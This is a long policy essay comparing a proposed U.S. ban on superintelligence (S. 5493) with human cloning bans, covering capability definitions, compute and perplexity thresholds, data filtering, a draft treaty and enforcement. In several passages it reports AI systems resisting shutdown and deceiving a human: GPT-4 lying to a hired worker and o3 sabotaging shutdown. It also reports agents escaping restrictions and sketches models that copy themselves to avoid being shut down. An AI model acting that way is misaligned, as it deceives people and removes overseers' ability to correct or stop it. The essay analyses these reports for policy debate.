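The other reason is that the bill bans systems with a "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning any characteristic that "could lead to" superintelligence. Reason, a libertarian magazine, counts six listed in the text. Press coverage and the sponsors' own statements indicate what they are:

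- automating AI research and development, or greatly accelerating it
- getting around restrictions to hack into computers
- helping someone design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons
- deceiving humans
- modifying its own functions
- probably, subverting commands to shut down, which the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* named as a banned ability when the sponsors announced the bill

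No one could develop, possess or fund a system that displayed even one of these capabilities, or deploy one, even inside their own company. The penalties cover reckless violations as well as deliberate ones. Besides prison terms for individuals, the sponsors' early summary included the "corporate death penalty" for companies, which usually means dissolving them.

Reason objected that the bill would outlaw existing AI. The best evidence for this is the sponsors' press release, which said that today's models can hack into computers and "can automate research to build smarter AI", both of which are on the bill's list of forbidden capabilities.

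Older models had some of these traits too. In a 2023 safety test, GPT-4 tried to hire an online worker to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, and told the worker it needed help because it had a vision impairment. In 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behavior in AI, told OpenAI's o3 to let itself be shut down, and o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 7 of 100 runs. A court would have to decide whether a system "displays" a trait that appears in 7% of runs of a test designed to bring it out.

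The sponsors could answer that they do want to stop today's leading laboratories. Sanders called for an immediate pause on increasingly powerful AI, and his office's announcement says that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all recently acknowledged that their AI had escaped human control and hacked into other companies' systems. But Casar told reporters that the bill would not pause all AI and that he was excited about medical breakthroughs, according to Roll Call. A laboratory looking for those breakthroughs would probably want a general-purpose model, and it is hard to think of a good one that can't deceive anybody, because writing a convincing villain or playing poker takes most of the same skill.

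American legislators have tried banning products by their traits before. In 1994 Congress banned "assault weapons", partly by naming models and partly by listing features. A semiautomatic rifle that took a detachable magazine was illegal if it also had two features from a list that included a pistol grip, a bayonet mount and a flash suppressor. Manufacturers removed the bayonet mounts and flash suppressors and went on selling nearly the same rifles. The listed features were easy to check for but had little to do with how deadly a rifle was. The traits in S. 5493 are much closer to what its sponsors fear, but no one can find them by looking at the product.

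### A shorter bill on self-improvement

Casar has since suggested a narrower bill. In November 2026 he posted "Ban RSI", referring to recursive self-improvement, and told an interviewer that a "skinny bill" on this alone should be a priority in the new Congress. He thought it might win some Republican votes. Another Democrat, Ro Khanna, had announced a similar plan in September. Stan (2026) reported in *'Civilizational extinction risk'* that Khanna's Human Control Over AI Act would ban self-improving AI until federal safeguards existed and add criminal penalties.

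A ban on self-improvement could resemble a cloning ban more closely than S. 5493 does, because it would forbid something a company does. The law could forbid using an AI system to design or train its successor, whatever else the system can do. But when the interviewer asked how a ban would work, Casar pointed to the longer bill, which, according to Reason, mentions recursive self-improvement once and never defines it.

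A definition would have to separate self-improvement from ordinary work at an AI company, where AI already writes most of the code. If an engineer asks a model to fix a bug in the training software, the model has helped to build the next model. If the model proposes a hundred experiments and the engineer approves them all without reading them, most people would say that the AI is doing the research. There is no dividing line between those two cases as obvious as the implantation of an embryo in a uterus, which a cloning ban can prohibit.

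The bill's phrase "greatly accelerate" suggests measuring the acceleration. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, came close to doing this on November 5. Reason reports that METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as models had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that the use of AI in research and development caused most of the acceleration. If more than half of the extra speed came from AI, AI alone raised the pace by more than 50%.

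Whether 50% counts as "greatly" is a matter of opinion, but Congress could settle that by writing a number into the law. Measuring AI's contribution would still be difficult. METR had to estimate how fast the models would have improved without AI's help, which nobody can observe. Well-specified tasks are also only part of what researchers do. A company facing prosecution would hire its own experts to produce a lower figure. Reason points out that a prosecutor could avoid this argument because the bill also covers systems that "automate" research, and "greatly" doesn't modify that word.

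Amodei's proposed waiting period avoids some of the difficulty because managers choose a specific date to start using a new model in their research. The law would still have to define which models are strong enough to require a wait, but not how much help counts as self-improvement.

### One case under each law

Liao and colleagues cloned monkeys by putting the inner cells of a cloned embryo into the outer layer of a fertilized one. This method would be a hard test for the cloning laws if, for example, a fertility clinic in Britain used it with human cells and put the result into a patient.

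Under the 2001 Act, a prosecutor would first have to show that someone had placed a human embryo in a woman, which could not seriously be disputed. The dispute would be over whether the embryo had been created "otherwise than by fertilisation". The defence could argue that the clinic started with a fertilised embryo and only changed its contents. The prosecutor would reply that the part that becomes the child did not come from fertilisation. After the Quintavalle case, a court would very likely convict, because the purpose of the Act was to stop the birth of clones.

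Lo's wording leaves less to dispute. The outer cells would not match the donor's, but the child would be nearly identical to the donor, and the technique wouldn't matter. Britain's present law leaves almost nothing to dispute, because the clinic has added cells to the embryo. In all three versions, the doctor knows what is about to happen and can still decide against it.

Now suppose that S. 5493 has become law and a company trains a general-purpose model to repair its customers' software. The training takes 4 × 10^25 operations. When it is over, tests show that the model can also plan and run some of the company's AI experiments without help. A lawyer would have to work through these questions:

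1. *Could the company start training?* The bill would pause work on systems whose training takes 10^25 operations or more until the new Department of Artificial Intelligence has staff and rules. After that a company would need a charter. This question has a clear answer, and the company could have worked it out beforehand.
2. *Does the model beat people in most domains or tasks?* That depends on how someone divides up human abilities. If debugging, testing and code review are three domains, the model wins more of them than if they are all programming. It also depends on whether "human" means an average adult or an expert.
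3. *Could it plan and carry out the destruction of humanity?* Nobody can run that test. Evaluators could only look for skills that would contribute to it, and then argue about how they add up.
4. *Does it have a precursor trait?* It automates some AI research, so probably yes.
5. *Is anyone guilty?* Recklessness in American criminal law usually means knowing about a serious risk and taking it anyway. The company's managers would have known that earlier models good at programming had turned out to be good at AI research, so a prosecutor would have a case.

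The model might have acquired the trait partway through training, when no one was testing for it. Withholding the model from release wouldn't fix this, because possessing it would also be a crime. Developers can take a long time to learn what their systems are doing. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, OpenAI took nearly two weeks in the summer of 2026 to discover that more than 1,000 of its agents had found a way onto the internet and were coordinating to break its restrictions.

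The bill would avoid much of its difficulty if it punished people only for keeping or using a system after a regulator had identified the trait. The regulator could order the company to stop, and anyone who continued would know they were breaking the law. But a dangerous system would then exist for at least as long as the tests took, and the sponsors want to prevent companies from building it at all.

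### Training compute as a legal yardstick

Only the question about training compute had a clear answer in the software company's case. But training compute measures effort, which doesn't determine what the training produces.

DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, released a model called V3 in December 2024. A common estimate of training compute is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × tokens of training text

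The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes a model that uses 37 billion parameters per token (a word or part of a word) and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. That training took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the bill's threshold. OpenAI's GPT-4, from early 2023, took about 2 × 10^25 by Epoch AI's estimate, twice the threshold. V3 did better than the original GPT-4 on most common tests, yet only GPT-4 would count as advanced under the bill's definition.

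The threshold would also go out of date, like Aguirre's cap. V3 came out less than two years after GPT-4 and needed only about a sixth of the computation. But legislators could hardly lower the threshold, because at 10^25 it already covers models that are no longer considered advanced.

Measuring the computation behind a model also raises accounting problems. A company can train a large model and use its answers to teach a small one, so most of the computation behind the small model happens outside its own training. The European Commission's guidelines for general-purpose models address this by counting the computation a developer uses to generate synthetic training data. Such rules are manageable, but lawyers will look for gaps in them, and none of the cloning laws needed an accounting standard.

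Compute works better as a reason to examine a model more closely than as the definition of a crime. The EU's AI Act uses it that way. The law presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations carries "systemic risk" and gives its developer extra duties, though the developer may try to prove otherwise. If the presumption is wrong, the developer does some unnecessary paperwork. Under S. 5493, a wrong classification could delay a harmless model indefinitely, or let a small, dangerous one go ahead until somebody noticed its traits.

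### OpenAI's perplexity limit

When Altman and Brockman proposed limits on how far AI may exceed human ability, they suggested a different measure, which came from OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage, and at each point it assigns a probability to the token that actually comes next. If those probabilities are p₁, p₂ and so on up to p_N, then

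perplexity = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(−1/N)

Suppose a model gives three successive tokens probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. The product of these probabilities is 1/64, and the perplexity is the cube root of 64, which is 4. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among four equally likely tokens. A better model has a lower perplexity, and a perfect one would score 1.

A limit on perplexity has advantages for a regulator. A developer can track perplexity throughout the first stage of training and stop before passing the limit, which isn't possible with a trait that testers discover afterward. Perplexity also reflects improvements in algorithms, which training compute does not, so the limit would not treat DeepSeek's V3 more leniently because of its low training cost.

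But laboratories can't use perplexity to tell where human ability ends. *Language models are better than humans at next-token prediction* (2022), by Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues, compared people with language models at predicting the next token in ordinary web text. People did consistently worse than even a small version of GPT-3, a 2020 model that could hardly sustain an argument for a page. By this measure, AI became superhuman years before many people worried about it. The laboratories would therefore have to choose a perplexity at which they think models become dangerous, and justify it with other evidence.

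Jared Kaplan, an Anthropic co-founder, replied on December 4, 2026, in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to work with OpenAI on the idea. He also argued that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game, and that limiting it would push laboratories toward more reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, which usually comes after a model has learned to predict text, the model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.

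An experiment in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) supports Kaplan's first objection. DeepSeek's researchers took the version of V3 trained only to predict text and gave it reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The model's score on a difficult mathematics competition for American high school students rose from 15.6% to 71%. A limit on the starting model's perplexity would have applied equally to both versions.

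Companies could also game a perplexity limit by making their models look worse, whereas evaluators are used to watching for companies that make their models look better. A company could leave the kind of text that the regulator uses for testing out of the training data, finish the prediction stage just above the limit, and teach the model the rest afterward. OpenAI's published record uses the company's own unseen code as the test text, but a regulator would need a text on which every company could be measured fairly. Cloners have no comparable opportunity, because an embryo is either in the uterus or not.

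Perplexity might still be useful if regulators combined it with tests of finished models. Kaplan's published figures show that two rivals can at least compare themselves on the same scale. But a criminal law needs a clear threshold, and perplexity is too loosely related to danger to justify a prison sentence.

### Leaving dangerous biology out of a model

S. 5493 would have the new department supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems. This assumes that someone can remove one capability and leave the rest. If so, a capability ban would forbid much less than its critics think, since companies could keep selling general-purpose models without the forbidden capability.

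Researchers have tested this most thoroughly in biology, by filtering a model's training text. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch. For some of them, they first removed documents about topics that might help someone make a biological weapon. They flagged documents using a list of suspicious terms, then used a second AI model to select which of those to remove. The filtering added less than 1% to the computation.

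The filtered models knew much less about these topics and did as well as unfiltered models on unrelated tests. They were also harder to retrain on the removed material, which matters most for open-weight models. When researchers deliberately trained them on up to 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, the filtered models resisted relearning more than ten times as long as models with earlier kinds of safeguard.

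*Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (2025), by Chen, Tucker and colleagues at Anthropic, reports a smaller effect from filtering out harmful information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Accuracy on a multiple-choice test of such knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing every answer would score 25%, the model's lead over guessing fell by a third, from 8.7 percentage points to 5.8. The model did about as well as before on useful tasks. This is encouraging for a research method, but it falls short of what a law forbidding the capability altogether would require.

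In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents, so that a model could still learn from the harmless parts of a page. They used medical knowledge as a safe substitute for dangerous knowledge. The filtered models lost as much medical ability as models trained with whole documents removed, but less of their other abilities. The method also worked better as the models got bigger. The largest filtered model would have needed about 7,000 times as much computation to match an unfiltered model at medicine. That model was still tiny compared with commercial models, so the trend may not continue.

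Some developers already leave a specific capability out of their models. Evo 2, a model of DNA that Brixi, Durrant and colleagues described in 2025, learned from the genomes of animals, plants, bacteria and many other organisms, but its developers left out viruses that infect animals and plants. As they intended, the model was poor at predicting the genes of those viruses but remained good at most other biology. Virologists lost a tool that might have helped them design vaccines. Jerry Kaplan warned of this kind of loss when he argued against banning superintelligence.

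No known method removes a capability with certainty, since people can later give a model back some of what its developer left out.

These experiments are encouraging for people who want to restrict AI's knowledge of biological weapons. Much of that knowledge is in specialized documents and has few uses in other fields, so a model can lack it and still write contracts and fix software. But most of the traits listed in S. 5493, such as the ability to deceive people or speed up AI research, don't come from a distinct set of documents.

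### How far AI abilities rise together

Whether a more general capability can be removed depends on how closely AI abilities are connected. Researchers have studied this by giving many models many tests and checking whether the same models do well on all of them. If they do, a single number for each model, often called a general factor, will predict most of its scores.

In the simplest case every pair of tests has the same correlation r. With k tests, the general factor then accounts for this share of the differences between models:

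share = (1 + (k − 1) × r) ÷ k

With eight tests, the share rises from 1/8 when r is 0 and each test measures something separate, to 100% when r is 1 and they all measure the same thing.

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) found that one factor accounted for about 80% of the differences in scores among dozens of models, on tests that included general knowledge, mathematics and programming. With eight tests, that would mean a typical correlation of about 0.77 between two tests. Three factors accounted for about 97%. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) also found a strong general factor across 591 models and 12 tests.

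*Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) found that models that were more capable overall also did better on questions about biological, chemical and cyber weapons. This supports Barnett's and Ball's worry that a ban on dangerous abilities would also restrict useful ones.

Other studies found more than a single general factor. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023) compared 29 models on 27 tasks and concluded that three related factors fitted the results better than one: reasoning, comprehension and core language modeling. Burnham (2025), writing for Epoch AI, found a large general factor and a smaller pattern that he named "Claudiness" because Anthropic's Claude models showed it most strongly. Those models were unusually good at working as agents and relatively weak at interpreting images and at mathematics. A developer's choices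 can therefore give a model a somewhat different mix of abilities, even if most of the difference between good and bad models is general.

AI abilities may be separable despite the general factor. The correlations describe models whose developers were trying to improve everything at once, with more text and more computation. Similarly, students at good schools tend to do well in both French and chemistry, but a school could stop teaching French with little effect on its chemistry results. The filtering experiments did something similar with dangerous biology. Separation would be harder for an ability that others depend on, as most school subjects depend on reading.

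The ability to do AI research is hard to separate from other abilities because it relies on programming, mathematics, and judgment about which experiments are worth running. Companies sell programming and mathematical ability to customers, and good judgment about experiments is useful in any science. A developer could leave AI research tasks out of a model's training, which would probably make the model somewhat worse at them. But the model could still debug AI training code if it could debug other software, such as a bank's.

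The same is true of planning to disempower humanity, which has no specialized literature worth removing apart from some science fiction. A developer can train a model to refuse to make or carry out such plans, and current models generally do, but the bill would ban any system able to carry one out, even if it refuses.

For biology, though, legislators could write something close to the British offense by forbidding anyone without a permit to train a general-purpose model on dangerous material named in a published list. A company would know before training whether it was about to break the law, and it could comply by leaving the material out. Inspectors could check the training data without judging how intelligent the model was. Virologists with permits could keep their own models. To write the same kind of law against automated AI research, legislators would have to put programming on the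 list.

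## Where could an AI ban be enforced?

A law against training AI on listed material, or with more than a set amount of computation, can be enforced only if someone can check compliance. Inspectors can check for cloning at fertility clinics, because every cloned child would have to start in one. The nearest equivalent for AI is the data center where a company trains a model. But a model has to be trained only once, and afterward anyone with a copy can use it somewhere else.

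### What makes clinics easy to police

Britain has one of the strictest systems. Its Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) licenses all of the clinics that create or store human embryos, just over a hundred in total. Each clinic names one person who is responsible for what happens there. Inspectors visit at least every two years, and the HFEA keeps a register of treatments going back to 1991. Creating embryos without a license carries up to two years in prison, and placing a forbidden embryo in a woman carries up to ten.

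The license covers everything a clinic does, so a clinic that cloned one child would risk its whole business. In March 2024 the HFEA suspended the license of Homerton Fertility Centre in London after freezing errors that may have destroyed some patients' embryos.

An inspector wouldn't learn much about cloning from a clinic's equipment, because the needles that remove an egg's nucleus are much like the ones embryologists use every day to inject sperm. The records are more useful, because British clinics have to trace each embryo to the people who supplied the egg and the sperm, and a cloned embryo would have no sperm supplier. Staff could forge the records, but they would also have to keep a lot of people quiet. The best result in monkeys took about 40 cloned embryos and ten surrogates for each baby. If each woman donated 15 eggs, as one of Mitalipov's donors did, 40 embryos would need at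 least three donors even if every egg worked. Each pregnancy would last for months and involve midwives and doctors who had no part in the plan.

Doctors who took part in human cloning would risk going to prison and losing the right to practice. If a cloned child were born, a DNA test could prove the crime decades later.

The HFEA, the UK's fertility regulator, has no power abroad, and some doctors will travel to avoid restrictions at home, as the New York doctor John Zhang did when he performed mitochondrial replacement in Mexico. But a doctor abroad still needs a clinic, donors and surrogates for each child.

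### From chip factories to app stores

Parts of the AI supply chain have fewer suppliers than anything in reproductive medicine. Most of the figures in this table come from *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a draft treaty that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California published in November 2025.

| Stage | How many matter | What an inspector could see |
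|---|---|---|
| Machines that etch the most advanced chips | One firm, ASML | Who buys each machine and where it goes |
| Chip factories | TSMC has about 90% of the market for the most advanced processors, and two or three plants probably make most AI chips | How many chips leave the plant |
| Chip design and memory | NVIDIA designs most AI chips, and two or three firms dominate their special memory | Sales records, and the large memory that distinguishes AI chips from phone chips |
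| Data centers | A fairly small number hold most of the computing power | Buildings, power use and heat, but not directly what the chips are computing |
| Laboratories | A few leading companies, with roughly 5,000 technical staff | Code, training records and the staff themselves |
| Model weights (a model's trained parameters) | Any number of copies | A file that fits on an ordinary disk |
| App stores and websites | Two main phone stores, but a great many sellers and sites | What a seller claims the app does |

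An inspector at a fertility clinic can question the people who would commit the crime of cloning. In AI, the stages with the fewest firms are the furthest from the forbidden act. ASML knows who buys its chipmaking machines, but it can't know whether the resulting chips will train a superintelligence or recommend films. An app store is much closer to the misuse, but it has to monitor a huge number of sellers, some of whom lie.

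Data centers are the best compromise, because training happens there and the big ones are hard to hide. The usual unit of size is the H100, an NVIDIA chip from 2022. The MIRI researchers think intelligence agencies could probably find a data center with as few as 10,000 H100s or the equivalent. They are unsure about one with 1,000, and they expect anything below 100 to be quite difficult to find.

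A ban would also be easier to enforce because AI computing power is concentrated in a few places. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. Those two governments could therefore inspect about four-fifths of it without anyone else's permission. But the capacity added each quarter doubles every nine months, so the amount to inspect is growing quickly.

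Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describes trade data suggesting that smugglers have already taken $3 billion worth of chips to China through Malaysia, despite American export controls. The MIRI researchers put the price of 16 H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, so $3 billion would buy about 96,000 of them. That many chips would be very hard to hide in one building, but smugglers can spread them over hundreds of sites. People trying to clone a human could not stockpile clinics in this way.

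### What the draft treaty would do

MIRI's draft treaty would start by controlling chips. Any group of connected chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility that inspectors could visit. Governments would have 120 days to find these clusters, move them if necessary and hand over a list with serial numbers. Moving chips after that would require 14 days' notice and approval.

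The treaty would then limit how much computation anyone could use to train a model:

- Above 10^24 operations, training would be illegal, with exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medicine.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, a developer would have to submit its code and data first. Inspectors from both the United States and China, standing in the building, would have to approve the run in writing, and the developer could use only methods from an approved list.
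- Below 10^22, no one would need permission.
- People could go on running models that already existed, but could not give them more than 10^23 operations of further training.

These limits are strict. Training DeepSeek's V3, released in 2024, took about three times the maximum compute. The Sanders-Casar bill's threshold of 10^25 is ten times the maximum, and a company could still apply for a charter above that threshold.

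The 16-chip rule complements the training limits. Sixteen H100s running at half their top speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second. They would reach 10^22 operations in about a week but would need two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a small undeclared cluster could therefore break the reporting rule fairly easily, but would need much longer to train a forbidden model.

Inspectors would also have to distinguish forbidden training from permitted uses of the same chips. With the methods of 2025, training needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could allow only slow connections. This partly answers Jerry Kaplan's objection that a data center might just be streaming movies. If inspectors still couldn't tell how the chips were being used, the operator would have to switch them off. Chips that report on their own use would make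 inspections less intrusive, but the researchers cite an estimate that secure versions are two to five years away.

Governments would also control or prohibit research on more efficient training of general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on better AI chips. To check compliance, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they work, and place auditors in some organizations. The people proposing these checks believe they are feasible because perhaps only hundreds of people are critical to the most advanced AI. They count about 70,000 if they include everyone who attends the top AI conferences.

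Nuclear inspectors already do some of what the treaty requires. The International Atomic Energy Agency runs more than 1,400 surveillance cameras worldwide, and American regulators keep two resident inspectors at each commercial nuclear plant. The HFEA can rely on a visit every year or two because a secret cloning program would leave embryos, patients and eventually a child. A secret training run might leave only a file and an electricity bill, so inspectors would have to be present during the run.

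In 2025 the draft assumed that existing models were not obviously capable of speeding up the creation of superintelligence, so it let people keep running them. That assumption is less plausible now, because by late 2026 AI was doing a growing share of the research at leading laboratories. A treaty signed now would have to monitor what people asked their models to do, which, according to the draft, is much harder than monitoring training.

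They also accept that governments don't yet have the political will to sign the draft. They offer it as a text to have ready, and suggest working toward it in stages.

### How governments could lose the option

*The Closing Window*, from August 2026, asks whether such a treaty would still work if governments wanted it later. Its author, Peter Barnett (not the Matthew Barnett who argued with Colbourn), helped write the draft. He lists 15 ways governments could lose the ability to restrain AI and rates how hard each would be to undo.

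He thinks four of them are reversible. Three are political, such as rival countries refusing inspections, and the fourth is people evading chip monitoring. Another six would be difficult to reverse, including chips spreading too widely to track and society coming to depend on AI.

Barnett rates the last five almost impossible to reverse, and all of them involve knowledge or software. Researchers might keep finding more efficient ways to train models, or might discover an entirely new method that needs little computation. A company might create a catastrophically dangerous model. Someone might release or steal it. Finally, a model might learn to survive without human help, copying itself to new computers and resisting attempts to shut it down.

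He counts a model as catastrophically dangerous even if it can't do great harm itself, as long as it could help people build one that can. This broad definition matters because training a leading model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but running it takes only a few. Once a dangerous model exists, governments would have to watch every small cluster that could run it.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because no one could prove to a suspicious rival that every copy was gone. Ordinary training puts copies of a model on many chips and saves earlier versions along the way. The developer, who has the best access, might also keep a copy on purpose. By contrast, an inspector can watch a fertility clinic destroy a cloned embryo and confirm that it is gone.

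Barnett's ratings are his own judgments, and he says that nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many. He concludes that governments should act early, since they may notice a point of no return only after passing it. That reasoning would have justified acting at almost any time in the past, so it can't settle when to impose a ban. It is more persuasive for the preparations he recommends, which are much less restrictive than a ban, such as requiring new chips to report their location and encouraging small customers to rent computing power from large data centers instead of buying chips.

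### A fixed limit and better algorithms

Barnett estimates that training becomes 3 to 60 times more efficient each year. The true rate largely determines how long a fixed limit on computation would be useful.

If the computation needed to reach a given level of ability halves every *h* months, then after *t* months it is:

cost(t) = cost(0) × 2^(−t/h)

*The Price of Progress* (2025) estimates that algorithms become about three times as efficient each year. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* converts this to a halving time of about 7½ months and lists it alongside two other estimates, of six and eight months.

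Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10^26 operations to train today, which would cost about $100 million at 2023 prices. If the number of operations required halves every 7½ months, training would cost about $33 million after one year, $11 million after two and $1.2 million after four. Cheaper chips would reduce the price further. Soon after the fourth year, the requirement would fall to 10^24 operations, the draft treaty's maximum, so a developer could train the model with the inspectors' approval. After a little over eight years, it would fall to 10^22, and developers would no longer need permission.

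The result depends heavily on the halving time. Barnett's highest figure comes from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, which looks at the cheapest model to reach each level of ability and relies partly on the author's own weighting of the results. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* estimates gains of only about 1.6 times a year when model size and the amount of data stay the same.

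| Yearly gain in efficiency | Halving time | Until 10^24 operations are enough | Until 10^22 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 times | 2 months | 1.1 years | 2.2 years |
| 3 times | 7½ months | 4.2 years | 8.3 years |
| 1.6 times | about 18 months | 9.8 years | 19.6 years |

Most published estimates are closer to the middle row. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two to six times a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale of ability and finds somewhat faster progress than earlier work did, though the results are broadly consistent.

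A ban might itself slow this progress. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues examined an earlier estimate that algorithms had become 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. For models trained with little computation, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times. Many of the improvements apparently improve efficiency only in very large training runs. This would help enforcement, because someone training in secret on a small cluster would gain much less from them than a big laboratory does. Gundlach and colleagues also suggest that growing computing budgets, rather than steady new ideas, may drive much of the measured progress. If so, a cap on computation would lengthen the halving time, and the middle row would be too pessimistic.

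The opposite risk is that AI takes over the search for better algorithms and speeds it up. Either way, the limit would have to keep falling, like Aguirre's cap. According to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, very fast progress could mean that soon after the leading models can help a novice make a biological weapon, novices can afford to train such a model themselves.

### How soon anyone can download it

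Most people who want a powerful model don't need to train one, because they can wait for a company to publish one. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures that wait by taking the best open-weight model's score on a combined index of tests and counting the days since a publicly available closed model first reached it. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

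Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months on Epoch AI's general index since January 2026, but the gap is larger for some dangerous skills. *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Barry, October 2026) found that the leading open-weight model for cybersecurity, GLM-5.3, scored about as well as the best closed models of six or seven months earlier. Kimi K3.1 Pro came out a few weeks later, so the cybersecurity gap may have narrowed.

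The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compared models on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on public benchmarks but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can prepare a model for a test they have seen, so the private results are probably the better guide to real ability. Laboratories also have unreleased models, which none of these comparisons include.

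Even by the longest of these estimates, a government that decides to forbid a capability only after seeing it in a closed product has less than a year to act before another developer publishes a model that can do the same. Current open-weight models can already cause serious harm. In a controlled test that Bogaart and colleagues describe, GLM-5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each.

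A developer can't recall a model it has published, because it no longer controls the computers that run it. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI stopped accepting new subscribers to its model Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing power. *China's open AI strategy is changing the race* (Krywko, 2026) explains that publishing the weights would let other organizations host and modify the model. That was a commercial advantage for Moonshot, but it also means that a government could not shut down Kimi K3 by later shutting down Moonshot.

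The draft treaty would not prevent people from running today's best open-weight models. According to *The Closing Window*, the weights of these models take up about one terabyte (1,000 gigabytes). The largest cluster that the treaty would leave unmonitored, 16 H100s, has 1,280 gigabytes of memory, so one of these models would just fit. The treaty's drafters accept this because they don't consider today's models catastrophically dangerous, but a catastrophically dangerous future model of the same size would also fit.

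### Banning training or banning use

A ban on training the most advanced models would apply directly to a few companies and several thousand specialists, most of whom work in large, visible buildings. A ban on a particular use would have to be enforced against anyone who wanted to break it among the more than a billion people who use AI, most of whom have no contact with inspectors.

Users' costs are also falling faster than developers' costs, by most estimates. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) found that the price of running AI at a given level of performance had fallen about 13-fold a year since 2023. If the trend continues, a forbidden task that costs $1,000 this year might cost about $77 next year and $6 the year after.

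Bans on use have some advantages, however. Misuse often has a victim who can complain, such as a woman who finds fake nude pictures of herself, whereas a training run hurts nobody on the day it happens. A ban on use can also still work after many failures, but a single failure could defeat a ban on training.

The law against reproductive cloning forbids a use, so scientists can keep the technique, and it can be enforced at clinics because anyone who breaks it must go through one every time. Few uses of AI have a similar point of enforcement. The closest parallel is a use that ends in a physical product. If someone uses AI to design a virus, for example, a DNA supplier may be able to refuse the order, whichever model produced the design.

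## Does public revulsion exist, and does it last?

Inspectors can't watch every foreign clinic or every home computer, so a ban also depends on people not wanting to break it. Revulsion is the usual explanation for why so few people tried to clone a child. Polls can show how widespread disapproval of cloning is, whether it has faded, and whether people feel anything similar about AI.

### Polls on cloning since 1997

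In a poll that Daar cites, taken the day after the news of Dolly broke, 88% of Americans called human cloning morally wrong and 6% called it acceptable. Nearly five years later, *Americans Oppose Idea of Human Cloning* (Jones and Carroll, 2001) reported that the same share, 88%, opposed cloning meant to produce the birth of a human being.

In a May 2026 poll, 86% of adults called cloning humans morally wrong and 9% called it morally acceptable (Gallup, 2026). Gallup has asked this question almost every May since 2001. Interviewers read out a list of behaviors in random order and ask whether each is "morally acceptable or morally wrong", regardless of whether it should be legal. In 2026 they telephoned 1,001 adults and asked roughly 750 of them about each behavior, which gives a margin of error of five percentage points.

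Americans' opposition to human cloning softened for a while and then hardened again. On average, 8% found human cloning acceptable in the surveys from 2001 to 2006, and 14% did from 2013 to 2018. Acceptance peaked at 16% in May 2018, a few months after the announcement of the first monkeys cloned by the method used for Dolly the sheep, but 81% still called human cloning wrong. In the two most recent surveys, acceptance was 8% and then 9%.

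The agreement is also unusually broad. Gallup's *Moral Acceptability Falls for Several Behaviors* finds similarly low acceptance of human cloning among Democrats, Republicans and independents in 2026. In 2001, more than 80% of both religious and non-religious Americans opposed it. In January 2003, days after Clonaid announced its supposed clone, 86% said cloning a person should be illegal. These polls are all American, so they don't measure opinion in other countries.

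Americans were much more divided about research cloning, and their answers depended on the wording. In November 2001, 54% supported cloning to help find treatments for disease, as long as it wasn't designed to produce a baby. When Gallup asked about cloning "human embryos for use in medical research", only 34% were in favor. The research would be much the same in both cases, but the second question mentions embryos and not cures.

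Most people who opposed human cloning in a February 2001 Time/CNN poll gave reasons other than danger. About a third of those who thought it was a bad idea cited their religious beliefs, 22% thought it interfered with individuality, 22% worried about questionable uses, and 14% said the technology was very dangerous. The poll is some evidence against a concern raised in The New Atlantis, which opposes cloning, that opposition could weaken if the procedure became safer.

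Gallup's question measures disapproval, a judgment that something is wrong. Disgust is a feeling, and fear is an expectation of harm. A person can have any of the three without the others. *Americans Register Strong Feelings on Cloning Issue* (Lyons, 2004) describes follow-up interviews in which cloning provoked strong and often religious feelings, so many people probably did feel disgust. But no one has tracked disgust for 25 years the way Gallup has tracked disapproval.

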